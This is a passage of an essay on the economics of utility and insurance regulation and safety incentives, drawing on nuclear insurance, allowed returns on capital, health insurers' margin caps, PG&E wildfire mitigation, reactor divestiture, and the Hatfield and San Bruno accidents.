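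Owners insure their own plants separately. The NRC requires at least $1.06bn of cover at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Owners buy this from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied the nuclear industry as a model for offshore drilling, reported that NEIL charged less to sites with INPO's top safety rating. At that time, INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more on analysis, and INPO then graded the site from 1 (the best) to 5. NEIL could read the grades in INPO's office but could not take copies. A company that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance.

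The members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) also bear its losses. Its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for a plant in Texas set a premium of $1.32m and let NEIL charge a further $6.62m. More recently, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, NEIL could charge members up to ten times their annual premium, though it had never done so. Members must have a good credit rating or provide collateral, so they cannot easily avoid paying.

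| Cover | Amount | Effect of a plant's safety on what its owner pays | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site policy for harm to the public | $500m per site | A credit or charge for its operating record | Mostly insurance companies |
| Shared charge for harm to the public | Up to about $158m per reactor | None, apart from the chance of causing the accident | Owners of all 95 reactors |
| Property and clean-up | At least $1.06bn per site | A lower premium for a top INPO grade | NEIL and its members |

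The property policy comes closest to rewarding safety properly. To do that, an insurer must be able to see how safe each plant is, charge each owner accordingly, and lose money if it gets the price wrong. NEIL can see how safe plants are through INPO, adjusts its prices at least roughly to match, and has members who will pay for its mistakes. But its policy covers only damage to the plant. Precautions that protect the plant often protect the neighbours too, as when they stop a reactor core from melting. At Three Mile Island, insurers covering harm to the public paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up was expected to cost $1bn. A precaution that only keeps radiation away from the neighbours, such as a stronger containment building, would probably do less to lower the risk that NEIL covers.

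The commission thought the premiums gave owners a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's advice. It also described a closed annual meeting where every chief executive heard every site's grade, and any whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the premiums rather than from embarrassment.

### Premiums and the speed of installing safety systems

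Dubin and Rothwell used a model to estimate how much difference a safety-based charge might make. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told owners to install better control-room displays, emergency procedures and response centres, but set no common deadline. An owner could save money by waiting for other companies to make the equipment cheaper, but risked an accident in the meantime.

In the model, the owner picks the most profitable date to install the system. The system costs the first buyers $17m, and half of that cost falls by 10 per cent a year. Installing it lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 per cent. State regulators let the owner put 90 per cent of the cost into its rate base, but do not let it pass the shared accident charge on to customers. Dubin and Rothwell then varied the size of that charge and the discount for owners that had installed the system.

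| Maximum charge per reactor, $m | Wait with no discount, years | Wait with a 30% discount, years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.81 | 3.64 |
| 65 | 3.58 | 1.65 |
| 105 | 3.43 | 0.54 |

When every owner paid the same charge, raising it from $5m to $105m brought installation forward by less than five months. Adding a 30 per cent discount at $105m brought it forward by almost three more years. Without a discount, an owner that installs the system slightly lowers its own chance of an accident but still pays in full when any other reactor has one. The discount reduces its payment whichever reactor has the accident. At $5m, though, even the largest discount brought installation forward by only two months, so the charge has to be both large and different for each owner.

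These calculations are for a hypothetical utility and depend heavily on the assumed costs and probabilities. A real scheme would have to judge a plant's overall safety, which is much harder than checking whether it has bought one system. Discounts for safer plants would also mean higher charges for others. Dubin and Rothwell found that plants with more long shutdowns caused by faults and operator errors had installed the control-room displays sooner. This fits their view that owners act faster when an accident is more likely, although the reason may instead be that the NRC pushed those plants harder. A Senate bill of the time would have let the NRC set lower charges for less hazardous reactors, but it did not become law, and owners still share the charge equally.

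### When customers pay the premium

Dubin and Rothwell had to assume that owners could not pass the shared charge on to customers, though they noted that utilities usually could pass on their ordinary insurance premiums. If the regulator lets a utility pass on its full premium, any premium savings from a safer plant go to customers rather than shareholders.

Suppose the gas company must insure against the whole $6bn loss, and either measure would save it the full $6m premium. When the regulator repays the cost of new pipe, it also allows an 8 per cent return on it. The table shows shareholders' annual gain from each measure, depending on which costs the regulator passes on to customers.

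| Costs that customers repay | Gain from leak surveys, $m | Gain from new pipe, $m |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the premium nor the safety measure | 2 | −0.65 |
| Both | 0 | 1.38 |
| Only the premium | −4 | −6.65 |
| Only the safety measure | 6 | 7.38 |

Only the first arrangement leads the company to choose the surveys. If customers repay both costs, the surveys earn nothing and the company prefers the pipe, as it did under ordinary cost-of-service regulation. If they repay only the premium, the company does nothing. If they repay only the safety measure, the company wants to remove the risk but still chooses the more expensive way. Fines and damages likewise stop deterring the company if it can recover them through higher prices.

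A regulator could avoid this by allowing every company the industry's average premium. A company with a lower premium would keep the difference, and one with a higher premium would absorb it. This would work for routine premiums if the regulator adjusted the average for differences in size and location that the company cannot change.

Such a rule is harder to keep after a disaster, because customers still need the service and the company may not survive without their money. General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, had to arrange $412m of credit after the accident to buy replacement electricity. In May 1980, regulators in Pennsylvania and New Jersey let it raise prices to cover that electricity, but not the interest on the money it had borrowed. They also removed the plant from the company's rate base because the plant was no longer "used and useful". Customers did not have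 to contribute to the $1bn clean-up until the undamaged reactor restarted in October 1985.

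## Does profit on capital inflate and steer safety spending?

Averch and Johnson predicted in 1962 that a utility would own too many assets if its allowed return exceeded its cost of capital. For decades economists thought the evidence for this was weak, because most studies had small samples or compared different utilities instead of following the same ones over time. Newer evidence suggests that a higher allowed return does lead a utility to own more assets. It is less clear whether the extra assets displace cheaper ways of keeping people safe.

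### How far allowed returns exceed the cost of capital

*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), a University of California working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, examined about 3,500 price decisions for American electricity and gas utilities between 1980 and 2022. Utilities typically raise about half their money from lenders and half from shareholders. Regulators can see what lenders charge, so there is little to dispute. Electric utilities asked for an average of 7.43 per cent on debt, and regulators allowed 7.38. No contract states the return shareholders require. Electric utilities asked for 13.2 per cent on shareholders' money, and regulators allowed 12.3.

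To estimate what shareholders actually required, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis used the capital asset pricing model, which many regulators also use:

Cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is the yield on government bonds. The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. If government bonds yield 4 per cent, a β of 0.6 and a premium of 5 points give a cost of equity of 7 per cent, while a β of 0.9 and a premium of 7 points give 10.3 per cent. Nobody can observe the expected premium, so a consumer group can defend the first figure and a utility the second.

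Under their central assumptions, the allowed return on equity has been 2 to 5 percentage points above the cost of equity since the late 1990s. Under assumptions that favour the utilities, the gap is 0.5 to 2 points. But those assumptions imply that utilities in the 1980s and 1990s earned far less than their shareholders required, which is hard to believe because the utilities kept investing heavily. American regulators have also allowed up to 4 points more than British ones, although investors may have good reasons to treat the two countries differently. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a gap exists, but its size is uncertain.

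Part of the gap may come from the timing of reviews. Allowed returns rise quickly when government bond yields rise but come down slowly when yields fall. A utility can usually choose when to ask for new prices, and it has no reason to ask while its old return is generous. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the gap was about 0.14 percentage points wider for each extra year between reviews. Regulators also often round the return on equity to a whole number, although a fraction of a point can cost customers millions of dollars.

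### What a higher return does to investment

A simple comparison between utilities with high and low returns would be misleading, because a fast-growing region might need both more power lines and more generous terms for investors. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis instead followed each utility from one price review to the next and estimated

Δlog(assets) = α × Δgap + λ + ε

Δ means the change since the utility's previous review. The gap is the allowed return on equity minus a benchmark, here the yield on ten-year government bonds. λ captures whatever affected all utilities at that date, such as a recession, and ε is everything else. The coefficient α shows whether a utility whose gap widened more than other utilities' also added more assets.

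They found that one extra percentage point of return on equity went with about 3.4 per cent more assets, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 6 per cent. The rate base approved at the next review was 2.6 per cent larger. For the $1bn gas network, a 3.4 per cent increase would be $34m.

In the earlier example, the regulator allowed a return of 8 per cent on all the network's assets when investors required 6. If shareholders supplied half the money and the regulator allowed lenders exactly what they charged, the gap on equity would be 4 percentage points, towards the top of the central range. If the estimate held for a gap that wide, the network would own about $136m of extra assets, more than the cost of the unnecessary $100m pipe.

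The estimate may reflect more than the effect of the return. A regulator that wants more construction, perhaps to create jobs, might raise the return to pay for it, in which case the investment plan would have caused the higher return. A commission might also become friendlier to its utilities over several years, allowing them more profit and approving more of their projects. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis looked for an outside event that had changed returns without changing the need for investment, but found none they considered good enough.

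They also could not tell whether the extra assets were new. A utility can enlarge its rate base by buying a substation from a sister company, which adds nothing to the grid.

Over the past three decades, customers overpaid by an estimated $7.2bn a year in 2019 prices, with a range of $3.1bn to $10.6bn. If utilities had owned no extra assets, the central estimate would still have been $6.2bn. About six-sevenths of the overpayment therefore comes from paying too much on assets that utilities would have owned anyway. The rest comes from the bias towards building, which most theoretical work has focused on.

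The Averch–Johnson model also predicts that a utility will replace labour with capital, but the evidence for this is thinner. Total operating costs did not change significantly when the gap widened, but most of an electric utility's operating costs come from generating power, so the total reveals little about spending on inspection crews. On local distribution networks, which include the lines along residential streets, a one-point increase in the gap was associated with 3.1 per cent more assets and 4.7 per cent more operating spending. If profit on capital had led utilities to cut maintenance there, operating spending would probably have fallen. The result is more consistent with utilities spending more on everything than with their replacing inspectors with equipment, but it cannot show whether they chose the right measure for any particular danger.

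### A cap on health insurers' margins

An American rule on health insurance offers a cleaner test of whether firms let costs rise when their profit depends on those costs. Since 2011, insurers have had to spend on medical claims at least 80 per cent of the premiums they collect from individuals and small employers, and 85 per cent of those from large employers. An insurer that collects $100 from individuals and pays $79 in claims must refund $1. Congress intended the rule to lower premiums.

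If C is what the insurer pays in claims and P is what it collects in premiums, the 80 per cent rule requires that

C / P ≥ 0.8

The most it can collect is therefore C/0.8, and its margin, out of which it must pay its own staff, is at most

P − C = 0.25C

Every extra dollar of claims lets the insurer keep up to 25 cents more. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims. It could comply by cutting premiums to $87.50, which would leave it $17.50, or by keeping them at $100 and letting claims rise to $80, which would leave it $20. If customers will still pay $100, the second choice is more profitable.

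The rule also removes the reward for saving money. Suppose the insurer pays $80 in claims and could cut them by $5 by spending $2 on tougher negotiations with hospitals. It would have to refund the $5 to its customers, so it would end up $2 worse off.

In *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Cicala, Lieber and Marone measured how insurers responded to the rule by comparing those that already spent enough on claims with those that did not. They classified each insurer by the average share of premiums it paid out in claims from 2006 to 2010, because a single unusual year might have put it in the wrong group. In the individual market, the low-spending group had paid out about 71 per cent of premiums and the other group 87 per cent. The second group included non-profit insurers, which the rule exempted. They then compared how claims per customer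 changed in each group after 2010, allowing for the groups' different earlier trends.

In the individual market, claims in the low-spending group rose 6.8 per cent more than expected. The gap grew from 4.8 per cent in 2011 to 11.2 per cent in 2013. Premiums may have dipped at first, but by the third year there was no clear difference. The share of premiums spent on claims rose by 7.3 percentage points, close to the 8 or so that these insurers needed to comply. In the group market, where the data combined small and large employers, the estimated rise in claims was 2 per cent, but this estimate is imprecise.

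Several other parts of the same health reform took effect around this time, including a requirement to cover customers' children up to age 26. These could explain some of the increase if they affected low-spending insurers differently from others. Cicala and colleagues also considered whether insurers had reclassified office costs as medical claims. Administrative spending did appear to fall, but by much less than claims rose.

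The evidence shows that insurers raised the claims spending that the rule rewarded, but not that the extra spending was wasted. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably lowered what patients paid out of pocket. If insurers had been offering stingy policies, their customers may have gained.

The result resembles the contract that pays costs plus a percentage, except that the insurer has to find customers willing to pay. It suggests that a regulator cannot assume a firm will meet a minimum-spending rule by cutting its profit. Unlike a utility commission, the regulator in this case also could not reject spending as imprudent.

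### How to stop power lines starting fires

California's power lines offer a closer test for safety, because utilities there can reduce the same danger with expensive assets or with cheap changes to how they run the grid. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after incurring $30bn in wildfire liabilities. It has since adopted a plan to bury 10,000 miles of line, which could cost customers up to $60bn. Among fires started by its local distribution lines, those that began when a tree or branch touched a wire in a district with high fire danger accounted for most of the land burned.

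In *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025) compared PG&E's main ways of preventing such fires. Burying a line puts it out of reach of trees. Extra tree clearing removes all vegetation within 12 feet of a wire, rather than the four the law requires. Fast-trip settings make a line's protective equipment more sensitive on dangerous days, so it cuts the power quickly when a branch touches the wire. On the worst days, the utility can shut off the power in advance.

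They trained a computer model on fires from 2015 to 2019, before most of these measures existed, to predict each line's daily chance of starting a fire. For tree clearing, they compared treated lines with untreated lines that had almost the same predicted risk. This was possible because PG&E had not sent its crews to the most dangerous lines first. For fast-trip settings, which PG&E had introduced on all its high-risk lines by 2022, they compared dangerous days before and after the change.

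| Measure | Cost | Reduction in fires started by vegetation | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | About $3m per buried mile | 100% | Assumed |
| Insulated wire | Not estimated | Not estimated | Too few miles in use |
| Extra tree clearing | About $250,000 per mile | 48% (range 3–73%), fading as trees grow back | Similar lines without it |
| Fast-trip settings | About $150m a year, plus power cuts | 82% (range 67–90%) on dangerous days | Dangerous days before and after |
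| Advance shutoffs | About $100m a year, plus power cuts | 100% while the power is off | Assumed |

Without these measures, there would have been 4.5 times as many vegetation fires in 2022 and 2023. Fast-trip settings accounted for about 80 per cent of the improvement.

Fast-trip settings are cheap even when the cost of the power cuts they cause is included. They caused at least six million customer-hours of cuts a year. Warner and colleagues used values ranging from about $2 an hour for an ordinary household to $80 for someone who relies on electric medical equipment, and more for a large business. At those values, the cuts cost roughly $80m a year. Adding the $150m for the programme and dividing by PG&E's 25,000 miles of high-risk line gives about $9,000 per mile a year.

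A buried line has to go around obstacles that an overhead line can cross, so replacing one overhead mile costs about $3.75m. At a 7.5 per cent cost of capital over 40 years, that is about $300,000 a year, more than 30 times as much.

Tree clearing, however, came out worse than burial. Clearing a mile costs far less, but the trees grow back, while a buried line should last about 40 years. A regulator that always favoured spending on crews over expensive assets would therefore have chosen the worse option.

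The comparison's main omission is insulated wire, which stays on poles but has a covering over the metal. It is an obvious alternative to burial, and also a capital investment. PG&E had installed too little of it for Warner and colleagues to measure its effect, and they could not assume that it worked perfectly. The comparison therefore does not show whether burial is better than insulated wire, the asset most like it.

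### The case for burial and the case against it

Fast-trip settings still leave about 18 per cent of the risk on dangerous days. Burying power lines almost eliminates the risk on those lines, without cutting anyone's power. It probably also reduces storm damage and the cost of replacing burned poles. Warner and colleagues counted only destroyed buildings, not deaths or smoke, so they probably understated what PG&E would gain by preventing the remaining fires. Those fires are also very hard to predict. One of them, the 2018 Camp Fire, accounted for two-thirds of the buildings lost to fires that PG&E's equipment started during the study period.

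The case against burial is that fast-trip settings have already removed most of the harm it would have prevented. Suppose an overhead mile causes $300,000 of expected harm a year, just enough to justify burying it if nothing else protects it. Once fast-trip settings remove 82 per cent of that harm, burial would prevent only the remaining $54,000 and save the $9,000 cost of the settings. The line would now have to cause about $1.6m of expected harm a year before burial was worthwhile. Warner and colleagues did a fuller calculation that varied the risk from place to place and included advance shutoffs. They found that, with the newer methods in use, burial cost about four times as much for each building saved.

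They estimated that PG&E could match the protection of its whole burial plan by using fast-trip settings and shutoffs, with little or no burial, and save about $30bn. Burial is also slow, and hard to reverse if the danger moves elsewhere. Warner and colleagues cite a 2023 brief from The Utility Reform Network, a consumer advocacy group, which estimates that a buried mile replaces only 0.64 to 0.80 miles of overhead line. The cost per buried mile therefore understates the cost of removing a mile of overhead line, which would be about $4.7m at the lower figure.

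In 2023 PG&E won approval to bury more than 1,200 miles of line, according to a news report that Warner and colleagues cite. In one programme, the CPUC now requires burial projects to have a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1. Whether a project meets that requirement depends heavily on what the utility compares burial with. If a project had a ratio of 2 compared with ordinary tree-trimming, and including fast-trip settings in the comparison quadrupled the cost of each building saved, the ratio would fall to about 0.5. The project would then pass only if the utility left those settings out.

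A plan to spend $30bn more than necessary looks like capital bias. Burying 10,000 miles of power lines at $3m a mile would add $30bn to the rate base. If the full amount were added at once, each percentage point of return above the cost of capital would give shareholders an extra $300m in the first year. Fast-trip settings need little new equipment, so they earn shareholders almost nothing.

But Warner and colleagues did not test PG&E's motives. They inferred that utilities would prefer assets because they earn generous returns, a claim for which they cited Dunkle Werner and Jarvis. They also noted that liability and public opinion push utilities to prevent every fire they can. A company that has just gone bankrupt over wildfires may well want to bury its lines even if it makes no profit on them. PG&E also introduced fast-trip settings quickly, which a company interested only in enlarging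 its rate base would have had little reason to do. The settings covered about half its high-risk area in 2021 and the rest in 2022.

### Safety assets without a profit

A legislature or regulator could let a utility recover the cost of a safety asset but earn no profit on it. The effect depends on who supplies the money. Suppose the gas network raises half its capital from debt at 4 per cent and half from equity at 8 per cent, which gives its average cost of capital of 6 per cent. Suppose the regulator also repays the cost of leak surveys.

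| What customers pay on the $100m pipe, besides its cost | Shareholders' first-year gain, $m | Effect on the firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8% on the whole sum | 2 | Prefers the pipe |
| 6% on the whole sum | 0 | No preference |
| Interest on the debt only, with shareholders supplying half the money | −4 | Avoids the pipe |
| Interest only, with the firm borrowing the whole sum at 4% | 0 | No preference |

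If shareholders had to put in money but earned no return on it, the firm would be deterred from replacing even a dangerous pipe. Borrowing the whole sum avoids this problem. If customers guaranteed repayment, taking on the risk themselves, and lenders still charged 4 per cent, the pipe would cost customers about $5.1m a year instead of $8m.

The surveys would still be cheaper, at $4m. A firm that earned no profit on either would have no financial reason to choose the surveys, and its engineers might recommend the pipe because they trust new pipe more.

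A firm that is liable for accidents may still prefer capital spending even if that spending earns no profit. Suppose the gas company must pay for all the harm it causes, customers repay its safety spending, and nobody earns a profit on the pipe. If surveys prevent 82 per cent of the $6m expected annual harm, they save the company $4.9m a year. The pipe saves it the full $6m, so it chooses the pipe. The pipe costs $2.65m a year more than the surveys and prevents only $1.1m more harm, but customers pay the extra cost. PG&E could have a similar reason to bury its lines even if it earned no profit on them.

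If a rule covered only safety assets and ordinary equipment still earned a surplus, the utility would gain by describing a safety project as routine modernisation. A commission could avoid this by lowering the return on all assets to the cost of capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that regulators fix the dates of price reviews in advance and publish their own estimate of the cost of equity before the utility proposes one. Judging by their figures, customers would benefit mainly because they paid less for existing assets, and only a little because utilities built fewer new ones.

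Electricity companies are slow to adopt some cheap technologies that have little to do with safety. Sappington and Turner cite sensors and control devices that let existing power lines carry more electricity, often for less than the cost of building new ones. Ending the extra profit on new lines would remove one reason to refuse such devices, but companies would also need a reason to look for them, such as a share of the savings.

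### Telling bias from an honest disagreement about risk

The most useful evidence would come from a change in profit that left the danger the same. If one state stopped paying shareholders a return on buried lines, researchers could compare its utilities' plans with those in similar states that made no change, much as Cicala and colleagues compared insurers. A sharp fall in planned burial would suggest capital bias, as long as utilities could still finance the work. If the plans did not change, fear of liability or a sincere belief in burial would better explain them.

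Researchers would need records of individual projects. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis could separate local distribution lines from power stations, but their data would count both a line buried to protect a town from fire and a line added to serve a new housing estate as distribution equipment. A better dataset would record the fire risk on each line, the measures the utility considered, and the expected cost and effect of each. Researchers might then be able to tell whether utilities with more generous returns chose burial more often for lines of equal risk.

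Publicly owned and co-operative utilities, which serve about a quarter of American customers, could provide another comparison because they have no outside shareholders to reward. If they buried as many lines as private utilities in similar country, profit would be a less convincing explanation for burying them. But they often differ from private utilities in what they pay to borrow and how much they could lose in a lawsuit, so researchers would have to allow for both.

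A utility's past forecasts may also reveal bias. Honest engineers will sometimes overestimate the safety benefit of a new asset and sometimes underestimate it. If a utility repeatedly overestimated the benefit of its assets and underestimated the benefit of inspections or changes in operation, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The commission could check the forecasts against records of small fires and equipment faults, which happen often enough for a meaningful comparison.

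The commission could also offer to pay the utility to leave a line overhead if the commission was satisfied that fast-trip settings made the line safe enough. At a 6 per cent cost of capital, one extra percentage point of return on a $3m buried mile is worth about $310,000 to shareholders over 40 years. A utility that wanted only that surplus would accept $400,000 to drop the project, but a utility would refuse if it expected to lose more than $400,000 from the fires that the overhead line would still cause. The commission would have to limit the offer to plans already submitted, because otherwise utilities would start proposing to bury lines just to collect the payment.

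## Does pressure to cut costs make firms less safe?

The theory of neglected tasks predicts that a firm under a price cap will skip precautions that nobody can measure, but not how often. American nuclear power is the best test because about half the reactors moved from cost-of-service regulation into competitive markets while the rest did not.

### Reactors that lost their regulated prices

From the late 1990s, some American states opened electricity generation to competition. Utilities there sold their reactors to independent power producers or transferred them to unregulated subsidiaries. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they saved on running the reactors. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety improved, although some policymakers had feared that these owners would ignore it.

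An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors. Nobody can observe a reactor's chance of a meltdown, so she used five safety measures from NRC records. Each year, the average reactor had 0.86 unplanned shutdowns or power changes, 0.07 fires, and 0.44 enforcement actions, in which the NRC cites or penalises an owner for breaking safety rules. The last two measures were workers' total and average exposure to radiation. Hausman chose measures that owners would struggle to hide. An unplanned shutdown, for example, shows up on the meter that records what the plant sends to the grid.

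Safety was improving across the industry, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have given the new owners too much credit. Hausman used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change at the reactors that stayed with regulated utilities:

log(expected events) = β × sold + reactor effect + year effect

"Sold" is 1 once a reactor has left its regulated owner and 0 before. The reactor effect allows for lasting differences between plants, and the year effect allows for changes that affected all plants at once. For unplanned shutdowns and power changes, β was −0.192, so the sales cut them by 17 per cent. The ranges in the table are calculated from Hausman's reported standard errors.

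| Measure | Change after sale | 95% range | Change for the same output | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% | −44% to −9% |
| Fires | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% | −80% to +10% |
| Enforcement actions | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% | −67% to −1% |

A 17 per cent reduction is about one fewer unplanned event per reactor every seven years. In the first set of results, every range includes zero, so chance could explain any one of the improvements. The results are stronger for a given output because the sold reactors also ran more of the time, which left more hours in which something could go wrong. Hausman cites work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that attributes a 10 percentage point rise in operating efficiency to the sales. Radiation exposure also fell, by 25 per cent in total and 18 per cent on average, but these estimates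 are imprecise.

State politics decided most of the sales, and Hausman found no significant difference in safety in 1996–98 between the reactors that utilities later sold and the others. But the reactors later sold had been running at only 70 per cent of capacity, against 82 per cent for the others, because of long outages at a few plants. NRC enforcement actions against the sold reactors had also been rising. Some of the improvement might therefore have happened under any owner, as the reactors recovered from a bad period.

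### Why a shutdown gives owners a reason to be careful

Hausman's explanation is that unsafe events close plants, and a closed plant earns nothing. She cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel plants. If the market price equals the fossil-fuel plants' cost, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 each day it is closed. In a sample Hausman checked, output stayed below half of capacity for an average of four days after an unplanned event and seven days after a fire. At those prices, an unplanned event would cost the owner about $1.8m and a fire about $3.2m, before repairs.

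A regulated utility in the same position would buy replacement electricity from a more expensive plant and could often pass the cost on to its customers, so it had less to lose from a shutdown than an independent owner. On the other hand, some maintenance requires shutting down the reactor, so that maintenance also costs an independent owner more.

The size of the improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in method and data. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that competition made reactors safer, but Lei and Tsai's criticism gives no reason to think safety got worse.

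The record of reactors in other countries is another reason for caution about the role of ownership. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, notes that reactors have become more reliable around the world since the 1970s, and that the sales explain only part of the American trend. Reliability still differs widely between countries, with American plants well ahead of those in other highly developed economies.

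Hausman's most important caveat is that meltdowns are too rare for the data to show whether the sales made them more likely. By 2009 about 50 reactors had spent roughly eight years under their new owners, or 400 reactor-years. At a 1-in-3,000 yearly chance of a meltdown, close to the NRC's estimate in the 1980s, the expected number of meltdowns in that time was 0.13. Even if the sales had doubled the chance, there would have been a 77 per cent probability of seeing none. Fewer fires and shutdowns probably indicate a lower risk of disaster, but owners have less reason to take precautions that rarely affect output, such as looking after spent fuel or guarding the site.

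In a later summary for a general audience, Hausman adds that the result depends on a strict safety regulator that can close a plant. She also warns that it may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, since an owner with no future profits to protect may skip repairs.

### Hatfield and Britain's railway

The best-known counterexample is the October 2000 accident at Hatfield, north of London, in which a train derailed on a cracked rail. Starting in April 1994, the British government had divided British Rail, the national operator, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Railtrack, a private company, owned the track and hired contractors to maintain it.

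According to an article from the Evatt Foundation, an Australian think tank, the rail was due for replacement the following month, and Railtrack would probably have replaced it much sooner if it could have agreed on a time with the engineers during the busy summer. Gerald Corbett, then Railtrack's chief executive, later told a parliamentary committee that engineers had been too marginal in the company and that "there is a conflict between performance and safety".

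Invented figures show how that conflict might work. Suppose closing a busy line to replace a cracked rail costs the track owner £200,000 now, but only £50,000 if it waits for a quieter month. Managers think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the rail will break in the meantime and cause a derailment, which would cost the company £100m. Waiting saves £150,000 and adds £100,000 of expected loss, so they wait. If the true chance is 1 in 500, the expected loss is £200,000 and the company should replace the rail at once, even if it cares only about profit. The decision then depends on whether the engineers who have seen the crack can persuade managers that the risk is higher than they think.

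Neglect eventually cost Railtrack a great deal. *Are Britain's railways costing too much* (Smith, 2004) describes early savings in operating costs after privatisation, then, after Hatfield, a reappraisal of how much maintenance and renewal the network needed. The government put Railtrack into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001, but that loss came too late to influence the decision about the rail.

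We can't tell from one derailment whether the railway as a whole became more dangerous. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, examined almost all fatal railway accidents and the most important non-fatal train accidents from 1967 to 2003. Accidents had already been declining under British Rail, so Evans extended the earlier trends past privatisation and compared them with the actual record. Every class of accident was less frequent after privatisation than those trends predicted. Only deaths in collisions and derailments were higher than expected, because one collision, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, was so severe.

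Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. According to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007), he estimated that about 150 people had probably survived who might have died if the old trends had continued. The rail analyst Christian Wolmar disagreed, telling the BBC that privatisation had contributed to crashes. Both could be right, since a reform can cause some accidents while the total falls.

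Evans's method is weaker than Hausman's because he had no British railway that stayed publicly owned to compare with. If accidents had been falling by 5 per cent a year, the trend would predict 77 after five years for every 100 at the start. A railway with 70 would look safer than expected, but new signalling or stricter inspection might have reduced accidents as much under British Rail. Privatisation also changed many things besides the pressure to cut costs. A wider review by Evans, covering Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan and the European Union as well as Britain, found few relevant studies and no evidence in them that rail restructuring had harmed safety.

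### San Bruno and the money for maintenance

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch PG&E gas transmission pipe exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. It killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes, according to ENR's *New Report Slams PG&E in San Bruno Blast*. An independent panel that reported to the CPUC blamed multiple weaknesses in PG&E's management and oversight of pipeline safety, a finding that the City and County of San Francisco (2011) quoted in its comments to the commission.

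PG&E's customers had been paying for maintenance. Overland Consulting, which audited the company for the CPUC, compared the money PG&E had collected with what it had spent. Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds* reports that the first audit found PG&E had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its transmission pipes. A second audit in 2013 covered the smaller pipes that carry gas to homes and businesses. Insurance Journal (2013) reports that between 1999 and 2010 PG&E collected $50m for improving these pipes that it did not use, or roughly $4m a year.

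The second audit therefore does not directly explain the San Bruno explosion, which involved a transmission pipe. Claims Journal (2013) reports that Overland blamed ineffective executives but could not say exactly how PG&E had spent the money. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said that in recent years it had spent more on improvements than customers had paid for.

The finding about transmission pipes is also disputed. Brattle, a consultancy that testified in the case, examined 12 years of operating and capital spending by PG&E's gas transmission and storage business in its *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*. It found that the business had spent at least as much as the CPUC had authorised, and it criticised the methods of the audit prepared for the commission's staff.

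A comparison of total spending can hide a cut in maintenance. Suppose a regulator allows $100m for new assets and $50m for maintenance, and the company spends $120m and $35m. Its total of $155m exceeds the $150m allowed, even though it spent $15m less than allowed on maintenance. We would need the detailed accounts to tell whether something like this explains the disagreement over PG&E. Neither analysis could establish that the missing work, if there was any, would have prevented the explosion.

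PG&E's position still differed from a reactor owner's in an important way, because a weak pipe can keep delivering gas and earning revenue until it fails.

### Leaks that customers pay for

Gas pipes rarely explode, but many leak, and each leak loses gas the utility has bought. A utility trying to keep its costs down would repair a leak whenever the repair cost less than the lost gas. Hausman and Muehlenbachs (2016), in *Price Regulation and Environmental Externalities*, tested whether American gas utilities do this.

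Utilities generally recover the price of leaked gas from their customers. Suppose a utility buys 102 units at $5 each and loses two to leaks. It divides its $510 bill by the 100 units it delivers and charges $5.10 for each, so shareholders lose nothing. In a 2013 survey that Hausman and Muehlenbachs cite, 19 of 41 state commissions said they gave utilities no incentive to control lost gas, or gave a similar answer.

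To find out what utilities spent on stopping leaks, Hausman and Muehlenbachs made use of a change in federal safety rules. From 2010, each utility had to assess the risks on its own network and produce a plan to reduce them. The rules put more pressure on utilities with leaky networks, which they compared with tighter networks before and after the change:

Cost of stopping a leak = extra spending on operations and maintenance / extra gas saved

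For every extra 1,000 cubic feet of gas per mile that a utility had been losing before the rules, it cut its losses by a further 430 cubic feet per mile afterwards. The extra spending was an estimated 48 cents per 1,000 cubic feet saved, while the gas was worth $5.67. The estimate is imprecise and could be zero, but even the upper end of its 95 per cent range, about $2.30, is less than the gas was worth. Utilities had apparently left cheap repairs undone until the safety regulator pushed them to act.

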